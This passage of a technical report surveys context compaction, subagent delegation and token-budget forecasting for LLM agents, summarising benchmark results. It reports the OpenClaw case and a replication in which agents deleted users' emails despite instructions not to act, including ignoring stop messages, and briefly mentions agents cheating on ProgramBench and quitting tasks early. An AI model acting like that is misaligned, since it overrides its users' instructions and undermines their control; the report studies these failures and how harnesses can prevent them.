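| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

The average is 56.7%. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only when a tenth of the history was kept. For other ratios, they checked only whether three of the models could match the requested length. When asked to keep 80%, the models typically kept 51% to 76%. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy a longer summary would preserve.

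Compaction did not necessarily cause the failures in the other 43% of tasks, because the agent had to finish in no more actions than the original run took. If the agent resumed with its full history, the original and new continuations would be two attempts from the same point. The new one would therefore exceed the limit and count as a failure up to half the time, unless the original run was unusually long. Chen and colleagues argue that three successes out of three make ordinary variation an unlikely cause of failure, but those runs did not have to meet this limit. They report no continuations with the full history under the same limit. More than 90% of failures in each kind of task came from running out of actions, and successful bug fixes typically used 86% of the actions allowed.

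Comparisons under the same limit are more reliable. Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue with only the task and no history. For bug fixes, they did this twice, once with the edited repository and once with the original.

| Cut-off point | Research, no history | Research, summary | Bug fixes, original files, no history | Bug fixes, edited files, no history | Bug fixes, edited files, summary |
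|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.9 | 52.9 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| 50% | 15.4 | 42.6 | 35.5 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
| 75% | 7.4 | 34.6 | 15.6 | 71.9 | 86.1 |

In web research, where everything the agent has learned is in its context, a summary added 26 to 27 points at every stage. In bug fixing, much of the progress was in the files, and a summary didn't help early in a run. Late in a run, an agent with no memory of its work still solved 72% of tasks from the edited repository, and a summary added 14 points.

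### Guesses recorded as facts

To find out what went wrong, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol list what an agent needed to know at each cut-off point, about 28 items per task, and then look for them in the summaries. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%.

Some summaries presented an open question as settled. One research task asked for the name of a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the cut-off, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which came from such a merger but has a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept searching and eventually found Veritas College in South Africa. One summary put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong school two actions later. All twelve summaries also kept the assumption that the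 school the question asked about had to be in a gold-rush town, which came from the agent's own search terms and wasn't in the question.

The opposite mistake is to reopen something the agent had already settled. In another task, the agent had rejected an article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Four either ruled the article out or only noted the mismatch, and the agent succeeded after each one. The other eight left open the possibility that the article was right. After those, the agent succeeded three times and used up all 39 actions five times, often rechecking the article it had rejected. A test that only counts the facts a summary keeps would not detect this difference.

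Guesses presented as settled appeared in the summaries from 57% of the failures where the agent stopped early and 46% of those where it ran out of actions. These figures cover only failed runs, and successful runs may have had similar errors, so they don't show how often an error caused the failure.

### Long projects with many compactions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tests compaction on much longer work. Agents had up to ten hours to reproduce a machine-learning paper (PaperBench) or train a small language model (PostTrainBench), and six hours to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read (ProgramBench). They worked in the OpenCode harness, and when the context reached a threshold, a summary replaced the whole history, including the task instructions.

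The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 averaged 15, and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer. The threshold had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores hardly changed. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely reached even the lowest threshold.

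They also compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold:

| Strategy | Result on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes the summary | 0.59 for GPT-5.4, 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| The harness also clears old tool outputs | Close to the first strategy |
| The harness also saves the full history to a file | GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24; the other two changed little |
| The harness removes older reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43; the other two changed little |
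| The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18; Claude Opus 4.6 changed little |

No strategy clearly beat an ordinary summary on any of the three benchmarks. But each PaperBench score is based on only about six runs (two for each of three papers), so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission, although no strategy had consistently lower failure rates.

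### Why the results differ

CompAct-Bench probably doesn't compress more severely than the other study. A tenth of a 160,000-token history would be a 16,000-token summary, far longer than models usually write. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models condensed 100,000 tokens to fewer than 900 with two common prompts. Some CompAct-Bench summaries had only around 230 tokens, but they covered the earliest bug-fix histories, which had just 2,300 tokens and which no harness would compact in practice. Within each kind of task, history length barely correlated with accuracy.

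Files explain more, because all three long benchmarks have the agent build something on disk that it can reread, much as it could in the late bug fixes that reached 86%. None of them resembles web research, where a lead the agent forgets isn't saved anywhere else. But files can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's earlier changes were also kept in the office tasks, which averaged only 32%.

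The other important difference is how much time the agent has to recover. An agent with hours left can spend ten minutes rereading files without lowering its score, but an agent with eight actions left may fail the task if it spends four of them finding a function again. PaperBench and ProgramBench also give partial credit, whereas CompAct-Bench counts only finished tasks. Raising the action limit in CompAct-Bench would show how much of the gap comes from lost time. If lost time is the main problem with compaction, bug-fix scores should recover almost completely. Web research scores should recover less if the agent has confidently recorded a wrong answer.

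### Lost instructions

ProgramBench forbids copying the original program and using the internet, and it requires an original implementation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* counts how many of these three rules each compaction summary left out. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 on average, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

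The average number of missing rules across models rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 2.65 in the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule that drops out rarely returns. Part of the rise may also come from a change in which models make up the average. GPT-5.3-Codex loses the most rules and compacts most often, so it probably accounts for many of the later summaries. The cheating that the researchers observed began before the first compaction, so the missing rules didn't start it.

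The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. Before compaction, users had given 269 instructions that still applied, and the next summary dropped 19% of them. The loss was 6.2% for specifications of what to build, 35.9% for instructions about how to work, and 36.8% for instructions about what to leave alone. The study didn't measure whether the agents then violated the dropped instructions.

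The agent can't rely on files to recover such instructions, because following them often leaves no trace. Suppose a user asks for an export button and tells the agent to leave the billing code alone and show its plan before each change. After compaction, the agent can see from the code whether the button exists. But billing code it has left alone looks the same as billing code it hasn't reached yet, and nothing in the program shows that it was supposed to present a plan. A saved copy of the conversation would contain both instructions, but the agent has no reason to search for them if it doesn't know they are missing.

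### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the approach had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

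The explanation is Yue's own, and it may be incomplete. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) reports that Yue had earlier tried to delete all instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought one might have remained. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026, Fortune) also covers the incident.

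Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summary prompt. The agent was instructed to suggest deletions but not carry them out, and the harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

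The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions, even though the prompt has a heading for constraints. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%), which is good evidence that losing the instruction makes deletions more likely. When the scripted message repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened partly because some summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

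### Protecting instructions

The simplest remedy is to ask for better summaries. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long chat histories and added a sentence to the summary prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. Even with the added sentence, the summaries lost most of the instructions, though these were hard cases because each history joined over a hundred separate conversations. Users can also repeat an instruction, but the gains level off by about 30 repetitions.

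Storing instructions outside the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the harness placed after every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions. A harness can also pin the user's messages, keeping them word for word, as CliffCompaction does with the task. Pinning needs no second model, and it usually takes little room because long agent sessions often contain only a few user messages.

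The position of the instruction matters too. In a test with six instructions, such as drafting emails without sending them, gpt-oss-120b could reply freely and call tools:

| What the model received | Replies that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 27.8% |
| Full history with the instruction at the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, then the instruction | 99.7% |

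Compaction followed by a reminder therefore worked better than no compaction. A harness could get the same effect by storing instructions in a file and loading it after each compaction. The harness has to load the file itself, because compaction may also remove an instruction telling the agent to reread it.

A permanent list can also preserve instructions for too long. Wang and colleagues describe a list that only grows. If a user writes "don't delete anything until I confirm" and later confirms, the old prohibition still appears after every summary. The agent may then refuse to act, or learn to treat the list as out of date. Pinned messages include the later permission, but the agent has to work out which message applies.

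An agent can disobey an instruction even when it is in the context, as the 13 sessions with deletions show. It is safer for the harness to enforce rules about actions that can't be undone. An agent that only has to suggest deletions doesn't need a tool that deletes emails, and a harness can ask the user to approve each deletion outside the conversation, so that a summary can't remove the requirement. Permissions can also block internet access or protect a folder from changes. They can't enforce an instruction such as "keep the changes small", so the agent still needs that instruction in its context.

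## When does it help to spread a task over several context windows?

An agent can split a task across separate context windows instead of compacting one long history. This reduces the most context that any one window must hold, and it works best when the parts need little information from each other. It usually takes more tokens in total, because each new window needs its own explanation of the task and some material often has to be read again.

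### How a subagent works

A subagent is a separate model run that does part of a task and returns only a result. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, describe a typical arrangement for web research:

1. The main agent calls a delegation tool and writes a brief for the subagent.
2. The harness opens a new context with the subagent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the brief, but none of the main agent's history.
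3. The subagent searches and reads pages in its own window of up to 64,000 tokens.
4. Its final report, with links to its sources, enters the main agent's context as a tool output. The main agent sees none of the steps in between.

If the subagent takes 20 turns at 3,000 tokens each, and the brief and the report take 1,000 tokens each, the main agent's context grows by 2,000 tokens instead of 60,000.

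A subagent starts with only the information in its brief. Lan and colleagues instruct the main agent to include why the subtask matters, what it has established, what is still uncertain and which leads it has ruled out. When a brief contained only an instruction, subagents tended to search aimlessly or recheck known facts. On 200 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a barely explained delegation tool and 57.7% with the full instructions. Those instructions also encouraged delegation and required sources, so better briefs probably account for only part of the gain.

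### Independent and dependent parts

Suppose an agent has to find every use of an outdated date library in four separate programs, and it assigns a subagent to each one. Each subagent needs the library's name, the location of its program and the format for its answer. It returns a list of files and line numbers, and doesn't need the other subagents' results to do so.

Suppose one subagent changes how a server sends dates while another changes how a phone app reads them. The first sends each date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If the second subagent's brief omits the unit and that subagent assumes milliseconds, the app will show every date in 2026 as 21 January 1970. Both subagents' tests may still pass, because each subagent tests its code against its own assumption. The main agent can avoid this by choosing the format before it starts either subagent, or by running them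 one after the other and telling the second which format the first used.

The two tasks also differ in token use. The table uses the agent from the earlier examples, with a fixed part of 15,000 tokens and 3,000 tokens per turn. Searching each of the four programs takes 20 turns. The date change takes 20 turns to read shared code, then 10 turns for each side. If two subagents split the date change, each would have to read the shared code.

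| Task | Arrangement | Peak context | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search four programs | One window | 255,000 | 10.7 million |
| | Four subagents | 76,000 | 3.6 million |
| Change server and app | One window | 135,000 | 2.9 million |
| | Two subagents | 106,000 | 3.6 million |

The search would overflow a 200,000-token window, and dividing it among subagents cuts the total input by two thirds because no subagent rereads another's history. Dividing the date change lowers the peak context size but raises the total input, each by about a fifth.

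*Trained Agentic Context Management* divides the work differently for each kind of task. To count something in a long document, an agent passes each half to a subagent, which divides its half again until the pieces are small enough to read. Each agent that divided its text then adds up the counts it gets back. To follow a value that changes through the document, each agent reads one piece, updates the value, and passes the value and the rest of the document to the next agent.

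A small Qwen model trained to work this way, with 8,000 tokens per agent, found isolated facts perfectly in documents of up to 320,000 tokens. When it had to follow changing values, its score fell from 100% at 40,000 tokens to 64% at 320,000. Its score for finding a document's most common words fell from 74% to 18%, which the paper attributes to a way of combining counts that loses information. A word can be common overall without standing out in any one piece, so agents that report only the most frequent words in their piece may drop it.

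### Peak and total tokens in practice

In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for an agent to use a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of job, such as converting a security scanner's report into a table. Normally, the agent loads the instructions into its own context and follows them. The alternative is to start a subagent that receives the instructions, does the job and returns only the output. They tested both in the OpenHands harness on 64 tasks from SkillsBench, with models ranging from small Qwen models to GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6.

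With the benchmark's human-written skills, loading the instructions worked at least as well as using subagents for every model. Few of those skills specified their inputs or outputs. The researchers then had AI agents write new skills that did. The scanner skill, for instance, specifies three inputs (the report's location, the severity levels to include and the table's columns) and returns a list of records with named fields. Subagents did better with the new skills, especially for the smaller models.

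For GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents lowered the peak context on over 80% of tasks but used substantially more tokens in total. For weaker models, the peak fell less and sometimes rose, apparently because these models often gave up early when they loaded the instructions themselves, which kept their contexts short. The new skills came from successful runs on the same 64 tasks, so a good way to divide the work had already been found, which isn't the case for an agent facing an unfamiliar task.

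Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, tested agents that had to decide for themselves where to divide a task. They model a run as a network that links each step to the later steps that depend on it. The best place to divide the run is where a single link joins two parts, because only one result then has to pass between them. They prove that a correct division at such a link never increases the total context processed. But they assume in the proof that the whole run is known in advance, whereas a working agent has to guess where the links will be.

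Their method, SAIGE, starts a subagent only where it predicts a single link. They compared it with one agent and three other multi-agent methods, allowing at most four agents. The table gives the scores and total input tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | One agent | SAIGE | Three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7, 475M | 75.5, 501M | 67.5–71.5, 533–621M |
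| NL2Repo (writing a whole program) | 48.7, 1,408M | 49.2, 1,282M | 41.0–47.4, 1,380–1,562M |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5, 2,805M | 55.2, 2,745M | 48.4–54.4, 3,240–3,895M |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6, 189M | 71.8, 185M | 52.7–65.9, 218–233M |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Luna follow much the same pattern. On the two programming benchmarks, SAIGE roughly matched a single agent, and the other three multi-agent methods always scored below it. On the other two benchmarks, SAIGE beat the single agent with both models. Across both models, the multi-agent methods read more input than a single agent in 25 of 32 comparisons. They also wrote more. On the research reports, SAIGE with DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote nearly three times as much as a single agent.

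### Branching and folding

In Sun, Lu and colleagues' *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), one agent does each subtask itself and then removes the steps from its context:

1. The agent plans in a main thread and calls a `branch` tool with instructions for a subtask.
2. It works on the subtask with the main thread still in its context, so it needs no second explanation of the task. It can't open another branch inside this one.
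3. When it has finished, it calls a `return` tool with a message describing the outcome.
4. The harness deletes everything between the two calls and adds the message to the main thread.

In one example, folding four branches reduced a 107,000-token history to 6,000 tokens. Unlike ordinary compaction, folding happens when a subtask ends, so it doesn't interrupt the agent partway through. The text before the branch also stays unchanged, so the harness can reuse its cached values. However, the main thread has to stay short because it takes up room in every branch.

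Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the agent when to branch. It attempts each task eight times, and each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. Ordinary training makes the text the model wrote in better attempts more likely and the text in worse attempts less likely. Their version, FoldGRPO, also applies penalties to particular tokens:

- Once the main thread fills more than half the window, its tokens lose 1 point, except in turns that open a branch.
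- If a second model judges that a branch strayed from its subtask, the tokens in that branch lose 0.2.
- Tokens in a turn with a failed tool call lose 1.

With $R$ for the attempt's score and $Q$ for the penalty (zero or negative), each token's training signal is

$$\frac{\max(R + Q,\,0) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. If four of the eight attempts succeed, both are 0.5. A token in a successful attempt then gets +1, or +0.6 in a branch that strayed. A token in an overlong main thread gets −1, the same as in a failed attempt. The penalties change nothing in failed attempts, because the adjusted score can't fall below zero. No separate reward covers the quality of the `return` message, so the agent learns what to preserve only from whether the attempt succeeds.

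They trained the open model Seed-OSS-36B and tested it on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and the 500 bug fixes of SWE-bench Verified. All the agents in the table had reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Context limit | Limit for the whole run | Research | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32K | 32K | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history | 327K | 327K | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summary when the window is full | 32K | 327K | 52.7% | 55.0% |
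| Folding, no penalties | 32K | 327K | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with penalties | 32K | 327K | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Folding therefore matched the full-history agent with a window ten times as large on bug fixes, with a difference of three tasks, and did better on research by twelve questions. Before training, it scored below that agent on both kinds of task. The penalties also shortened the main thread, as intended. On research questions, the thread averaged 7,800 tokens with the penalties and 22,300 without them, even though the agent processed over 100,000 tokens in total.

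Some of the trained folding agent's gain may come from doing more work, since it made 19 tool calls per research question, compared with 10 for the full-history agent with the large window. When the folding agent ran several branches at once, it read 110 pages instead of 80, but its score of 61.3% was no further improvement, possibly because each search in these questions depends on what the last one found.

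### Fresh sessions with handover files

A long project can also run as a series of sessions, each starting with an empty history and continuing from files that the previous one left. Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends this procedure for software projects:

1. An initial session writes a checklist of features and a progress log, and records how to start the program.
2. Each later session reads these files, works on one feature and tests it as a user would before marking it complete.
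3. Before it ends, the session updates the log with what it finished and what remains.

The checklist and the limit of one feature per session address two failures described in VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's early work. Agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the program existed and declare the job done.

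In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what a new session loses when it receives only the project's files. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 bug-fixing tasks and had another agent take over from the same files, with or without a record of the earlier work. The table gives results for two of the three models that took over. The input counts cover only the new agent's work.

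| What the new agent received | Qwen solved | Qwen input | Devstral solved | Devstral input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 1.63M | 34.3% | 3.94M |
| Files and full record | 52.5% | 0.81M | 49.2% | 1.66M |
| Files and a summary | 51.4% | 0.60M | 43.6% | 2.30M |
| Files and notes under fixed headings | 50.8% | 0.66M | 44.8% | 2.30M |

Without a record, agents spent much of their effort rediscovering what had already happened. This was worst when the first agent had seen a test fail and changed the code in response, because the files show neither the failure nor the reason for the change. Notes saved most of this effort and kept the first request to about 10,000 characters, compared with 87,000 for the full record. The notes had less effect on how many tasks the agents solved, and Qwen's gain could be due to chance.

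The new agent can also have access to the complete history without reading it all. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), an agent whose window fills up gives a subagent the rest of the task and a reference to the whole conversation.

Whether fresh sessions help enough to justify using them depends on the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Compaction alone didn't fix this. Starting a fresh session did, but it used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complicated. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the company dropped the resets and went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as an example of how a harness can remain in use after the weakness it was built for has gone.

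### Can models delegate well?

Giving an agent subagents can make it perform worse. In LOCA-bench's 128K environments, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of tasks in a plain loop but only 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, which encourages the use of subagents. On tasks involving the course platform Canvas, Zeng and colleagues saw it start many subagents to collect quizzes and assignments without giving them the tools they needed. The subagents found nothing useful, so the main agent had to start over with much of its context already used up, and it made up some of the details. The harness has other features, including compaction, so subagents may not explain the whole difference. Calling tools from code, using Anthropic's implementation, raised the score to 49.3%.

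Without training, other models delegate badly in different ways. In tests for *Trained Agentic Context Management*, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes passed the entire question to a subagent unchanged, which achieves nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents sensibly but started so many subagents that a 100-question test cost over $300, and it still overcounted.

Training a model to delegate can improve its results. Lan and colleagues started with a model that never used the delegation tool. After they trained it on successful examples of delegation, its BrowseComp score rose from 43.4% to 68.1%. About a third of that gain probably reflects better research in general, because the trained model also scored 8.5 points higher than the original on a subset of the questions when neither could delegate. Moonshot has used reinforcement learning to train the main agent in Kimi K2.5 to coordinate up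 to 100 subagents, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

Even recent models don't delegate reliably. In one task from *Singularity-Bench* (2026), an agent improves a server that runs a language model on four graphics processors (GPUs), and is scored on the income the server would earn per GPU-hour. When subagents were optional, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol used any. Requiring them raised Opus 5.5's result from $7.31 to $10.32 but cut GPT-6.1 Sol's from $9.70 to $2.09. These seem to be single runs, so the exact amounts mean little. According to the logs, GPT-6.1 Sol rebuilt the server's engine when it worked alone. With subagents, it kept the original design and handed out small code changes to subagents that had no access to the GPUs, which helps explain the drop.

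## Can agents tell how much room a task will need?

To avoid running out of room, an agent has to know how much of its context window is free and how much the rest of the task will use. The harness tracks the free space, but the agent can only estimate what the rest of the task will use, because that depends on steps it hasn't taken yet.

After 40 turns, the agent from the earlier examples has 135,000 tokens in its context. With 20,000 reserved for a reply, it can add another 45,000, or 15 ordinary turns. It can carry on as before if the task needs 10 more turns, but if the task needs 30, it should start clearing old outputs or hand some of the work to a subagent. The harness can report the 45,000 tokens, but the agent has to guess how many more turns the task will need.

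### Reporting the remaining room

Anthropic's *Context windows* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive updates on their remaining context. The API states the window's size in the system prompt. After each tool call, it adds a line with the tokens used and left, for example 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000 remaining. No other Claude model gets these lines automatically, though a harness can add its own.

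Such reports were the context-awareness strategy that Zeng and colleagues tested in LOCA-bench's 128K environments. The table sets the scores beside the length of the runs:

| Model | Window | Score without reports | Score with reports | Average trajectory without | Average trajectory with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 21.3% | 33.3% | 101K | 142K |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 38.7% | 41.3% | 141K | 617K |
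| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 10.7% | 4.0% | 191K | 149K |

The trajectory lengths may explain why the reports helped one model and hurt another. Gemini 3 Flash had been reading too little, and it read 40% more text once the reports showed it had plenty of room. DeepSeek-V3.2 was already overrunning its small window, so its reports showed little room, and it did less. This explanation is a guess, and some of the change in the scores could be due to chance.

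GPT-5.2's trajectories became more than four times as long, but it completed only two more tasks. The average trajectory was longer than the model's context window, so at least some runs must have lost their early text. Zeng and colleagues think the reports gave the model a sense of urgency that made it quicker to act.

### Context anxiety

Some models rush or stop when they estimate that their context window is nearly full, even if it isn't. Developers call this context anxiety. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described it in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Sonnet 4.5 summarised its progress, took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the limit, sometimes with plenty of room left. It also wrote more notes for itself as the window filled, and in some cases used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

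The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. This is odd if the API was giving it exact counts after every tool call, but Cognition doesn't mention those counts, so it's unclear whether Devin's version of the model received them.

Instructions at the start of the conversation didn't stop the behaviour, so Cognition had to repeat them at the end of the prompt. Enabling the model's million-token window but capping the context at 200,000 tokens worked better. The model then worked normally, apparently because it estimated that it had plenty of room.

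Anthropic had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5, so its harness used fresh sessions until Opus 4.5 made them unnecessary. It also advised developers to tell the model if their harness compacts the context, since the model might otherwise try to wrap up early. That advice makes sense because finishing early is reasonable when the context really is about to run out.

Later Claude models seem to have the problem much less. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in very long sessions that model may occasionally propose a new session, offer to hand over its work or cut the work short, mostly when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide doesn't cover the newer Fable 5.2. All of these accounts concern Claude models and are developers' impressions, without figures for how often the behaviour occurs.

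Anthropic now recommends hiding such counts where possible, or otherwise telling the model that it has ample context and should continue. That reassurance is close enough to the truth if the harness compacts automatically, but if it doesn't, it could lead the agent to start something it has no room to finish.

### Countdowns for spending

Anthropic offers a countdown for recent models, including Fable 5.2, but it tracks a token budget rather than the space left in the context window. In Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer sets this budget for everything the model does in response to one user message. The model sees how many tokens are left and is supposed to pace itself and finish properly before they run out. The countdown is meant to make the model wrap up early, which is otherwise a fault when the context window has room.

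The countdown subtracts each token only once, when the model writes it or first reads it, even though the harness resends the history with each request. In the documentation's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens audits a repository in three requests. It writes 15,000 tokens, including its thinking, tool calls and report, and reads 4,000 tokens of tool output, which leaves 81,000.

Compaction doesn't restore the budget, so an agent can have a nearly empty context window but almost none of its budget left. The budget is only advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action.

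The developer has to choose the budget. Anthropic suggests running typical tasks without one, recording what they use, and starting with a budget that 99% of them stay below. Because this forecast is based on past runs, the agent can't use it to tell whether its current task is unusually long.

### Asking the agent for a forecast

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can make that forecast themselves, partway through a task. The method replays recorded runs:

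1. An agent works on a task while the researchers record every turn, its token use and the final outcome.
2. The researchers show the same model the recording up to a certain turn, along with the tokens used so far and the total budget.
3. The model either gives a lower and an upper limit for the tokens it still needs or answers "impossible".
4. They repeat this for every turn except the last and compare each answer with what happened in the recording. For SWE-bench, where runs are long, they use a sample of turns.

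Asking for estimates during the original run would have used tokens and mixed them with the tokens used for the task. Replaying the run avoids this, but it also means the estimates never influenced what the agent did.

The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments:

| Environment | Task | What the model has to forecast |
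|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a grid | Tokens, with a budget of 2,500 |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that take several searches | Tokens, with a budget of 3,500 |
| SWE-bench | Fix bugs in real software projects | Tokens, with a separate budget for each model |
| Warehouse | Manage stock, orders and credit for an electronics distributor | Money, weeks and storage space |

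Warehouse has no built-in pass or fail, so the researchers gave each recording a cash target and limits on the three resources, set so that the recorded run met them in half the cases.

For runs that succeeded, they score each interval for accuracy and precision. If the model gives the interval from $L$ to $H$ and the run actually needed $R$ more tokens, the score is

$$S = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{H - L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L \le R \le H, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

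Suppose the agent in the example finishes 10 turns after turn 40, so it needed another 30,000 tokens. These are the scores for four possible answers:

| Answer at turn 40 | Contains 30,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 to 36,000 | Yes | 1 − 12,000/30,000 = 0.6 |
| 10,000 to 28,000 | No | 0 |
| 10,000 to 44,000 | Yes | 0, because the interval is wider than 30,000 |
| "Impossible" | No | 0 |

The answer "10,000 to 44,000" scores zero, but the agent has room for 45,000 tokens, so it could still use that answer to conclude correctly that the rest of the task fits. An estimate with a low score can still be useful for planning, which is one reason to look separately at whether models can tell if a task is still possible.

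### How good the forecasts are

Of the four environments, SWE-bench most resembles the long tasks that fill a context window. The feasibility score in the table combines precision and recall separately for the answers "possible" and "impossible", then averages the two results.

| Model | Tasks solved | Feasibility score | Intervals containing the true value | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
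| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 51.1% | 30.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 58.2% | 23.2% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 40.2% | 44.3% | 0.115 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 0.021 |

Even the best model's intervals missed the true value more than half the time. Across all environments, models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at forecasting (correlation of about 0.35).

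Estimates were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment, and weaker models tended to give more optimistic estimates. Low estimates are worse for an agent with limited room because they can leave it in the middle of a step that doesn't fit, while high ones may lead it to compact earlier than necessary.

Seeing more of the run didn't reliably help. In Warehouse, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 33.3% on feasibility after the first turn, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to every case in an evenly split set. Over all turns, they scored 63% and 65%. But on SWE-bench, Qwen3 scored 47.6% after the first turn and 35.1% over all turns.

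Models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

### Why forecasting is difficult

Much of the difficulty is probably in predicting the number of turns. The agent in the example has used 3,000 tokens per turn, so if it knew that the task would take 50 turns, it could multiply and subtract to get the remaining 30,000. Lin and colleagues tried this calculation in Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed. The models usually estimated storage space better than the calculation did, but the calculation was often just as good for cost. A coding agent can't do this calculation because it doesn't know whether the next test will pass or reveal another bug.

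Variation between attempts also limits how precise any forecast can be. BAGEN compares each estimate with one recorded ending, but the same agent might have finished differently on another attempt. In the coding runs of Bai, Huang and colleagues, total tokens typically varied twofold between attempts at the same task. Most of those tokens come from re-reading, so the total grows roughly with the square of the amount of new text, which probably varied only by a factor of about 1.4.

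If a task needs between 40,000 and 56,000 new tokens depending on luck, a forecast of exactly this range scores between 0.60 and 0.71. The models' average scores on SWE-bench were 0.16 or lower, so variation between runs probably explains only a small part of their errors.

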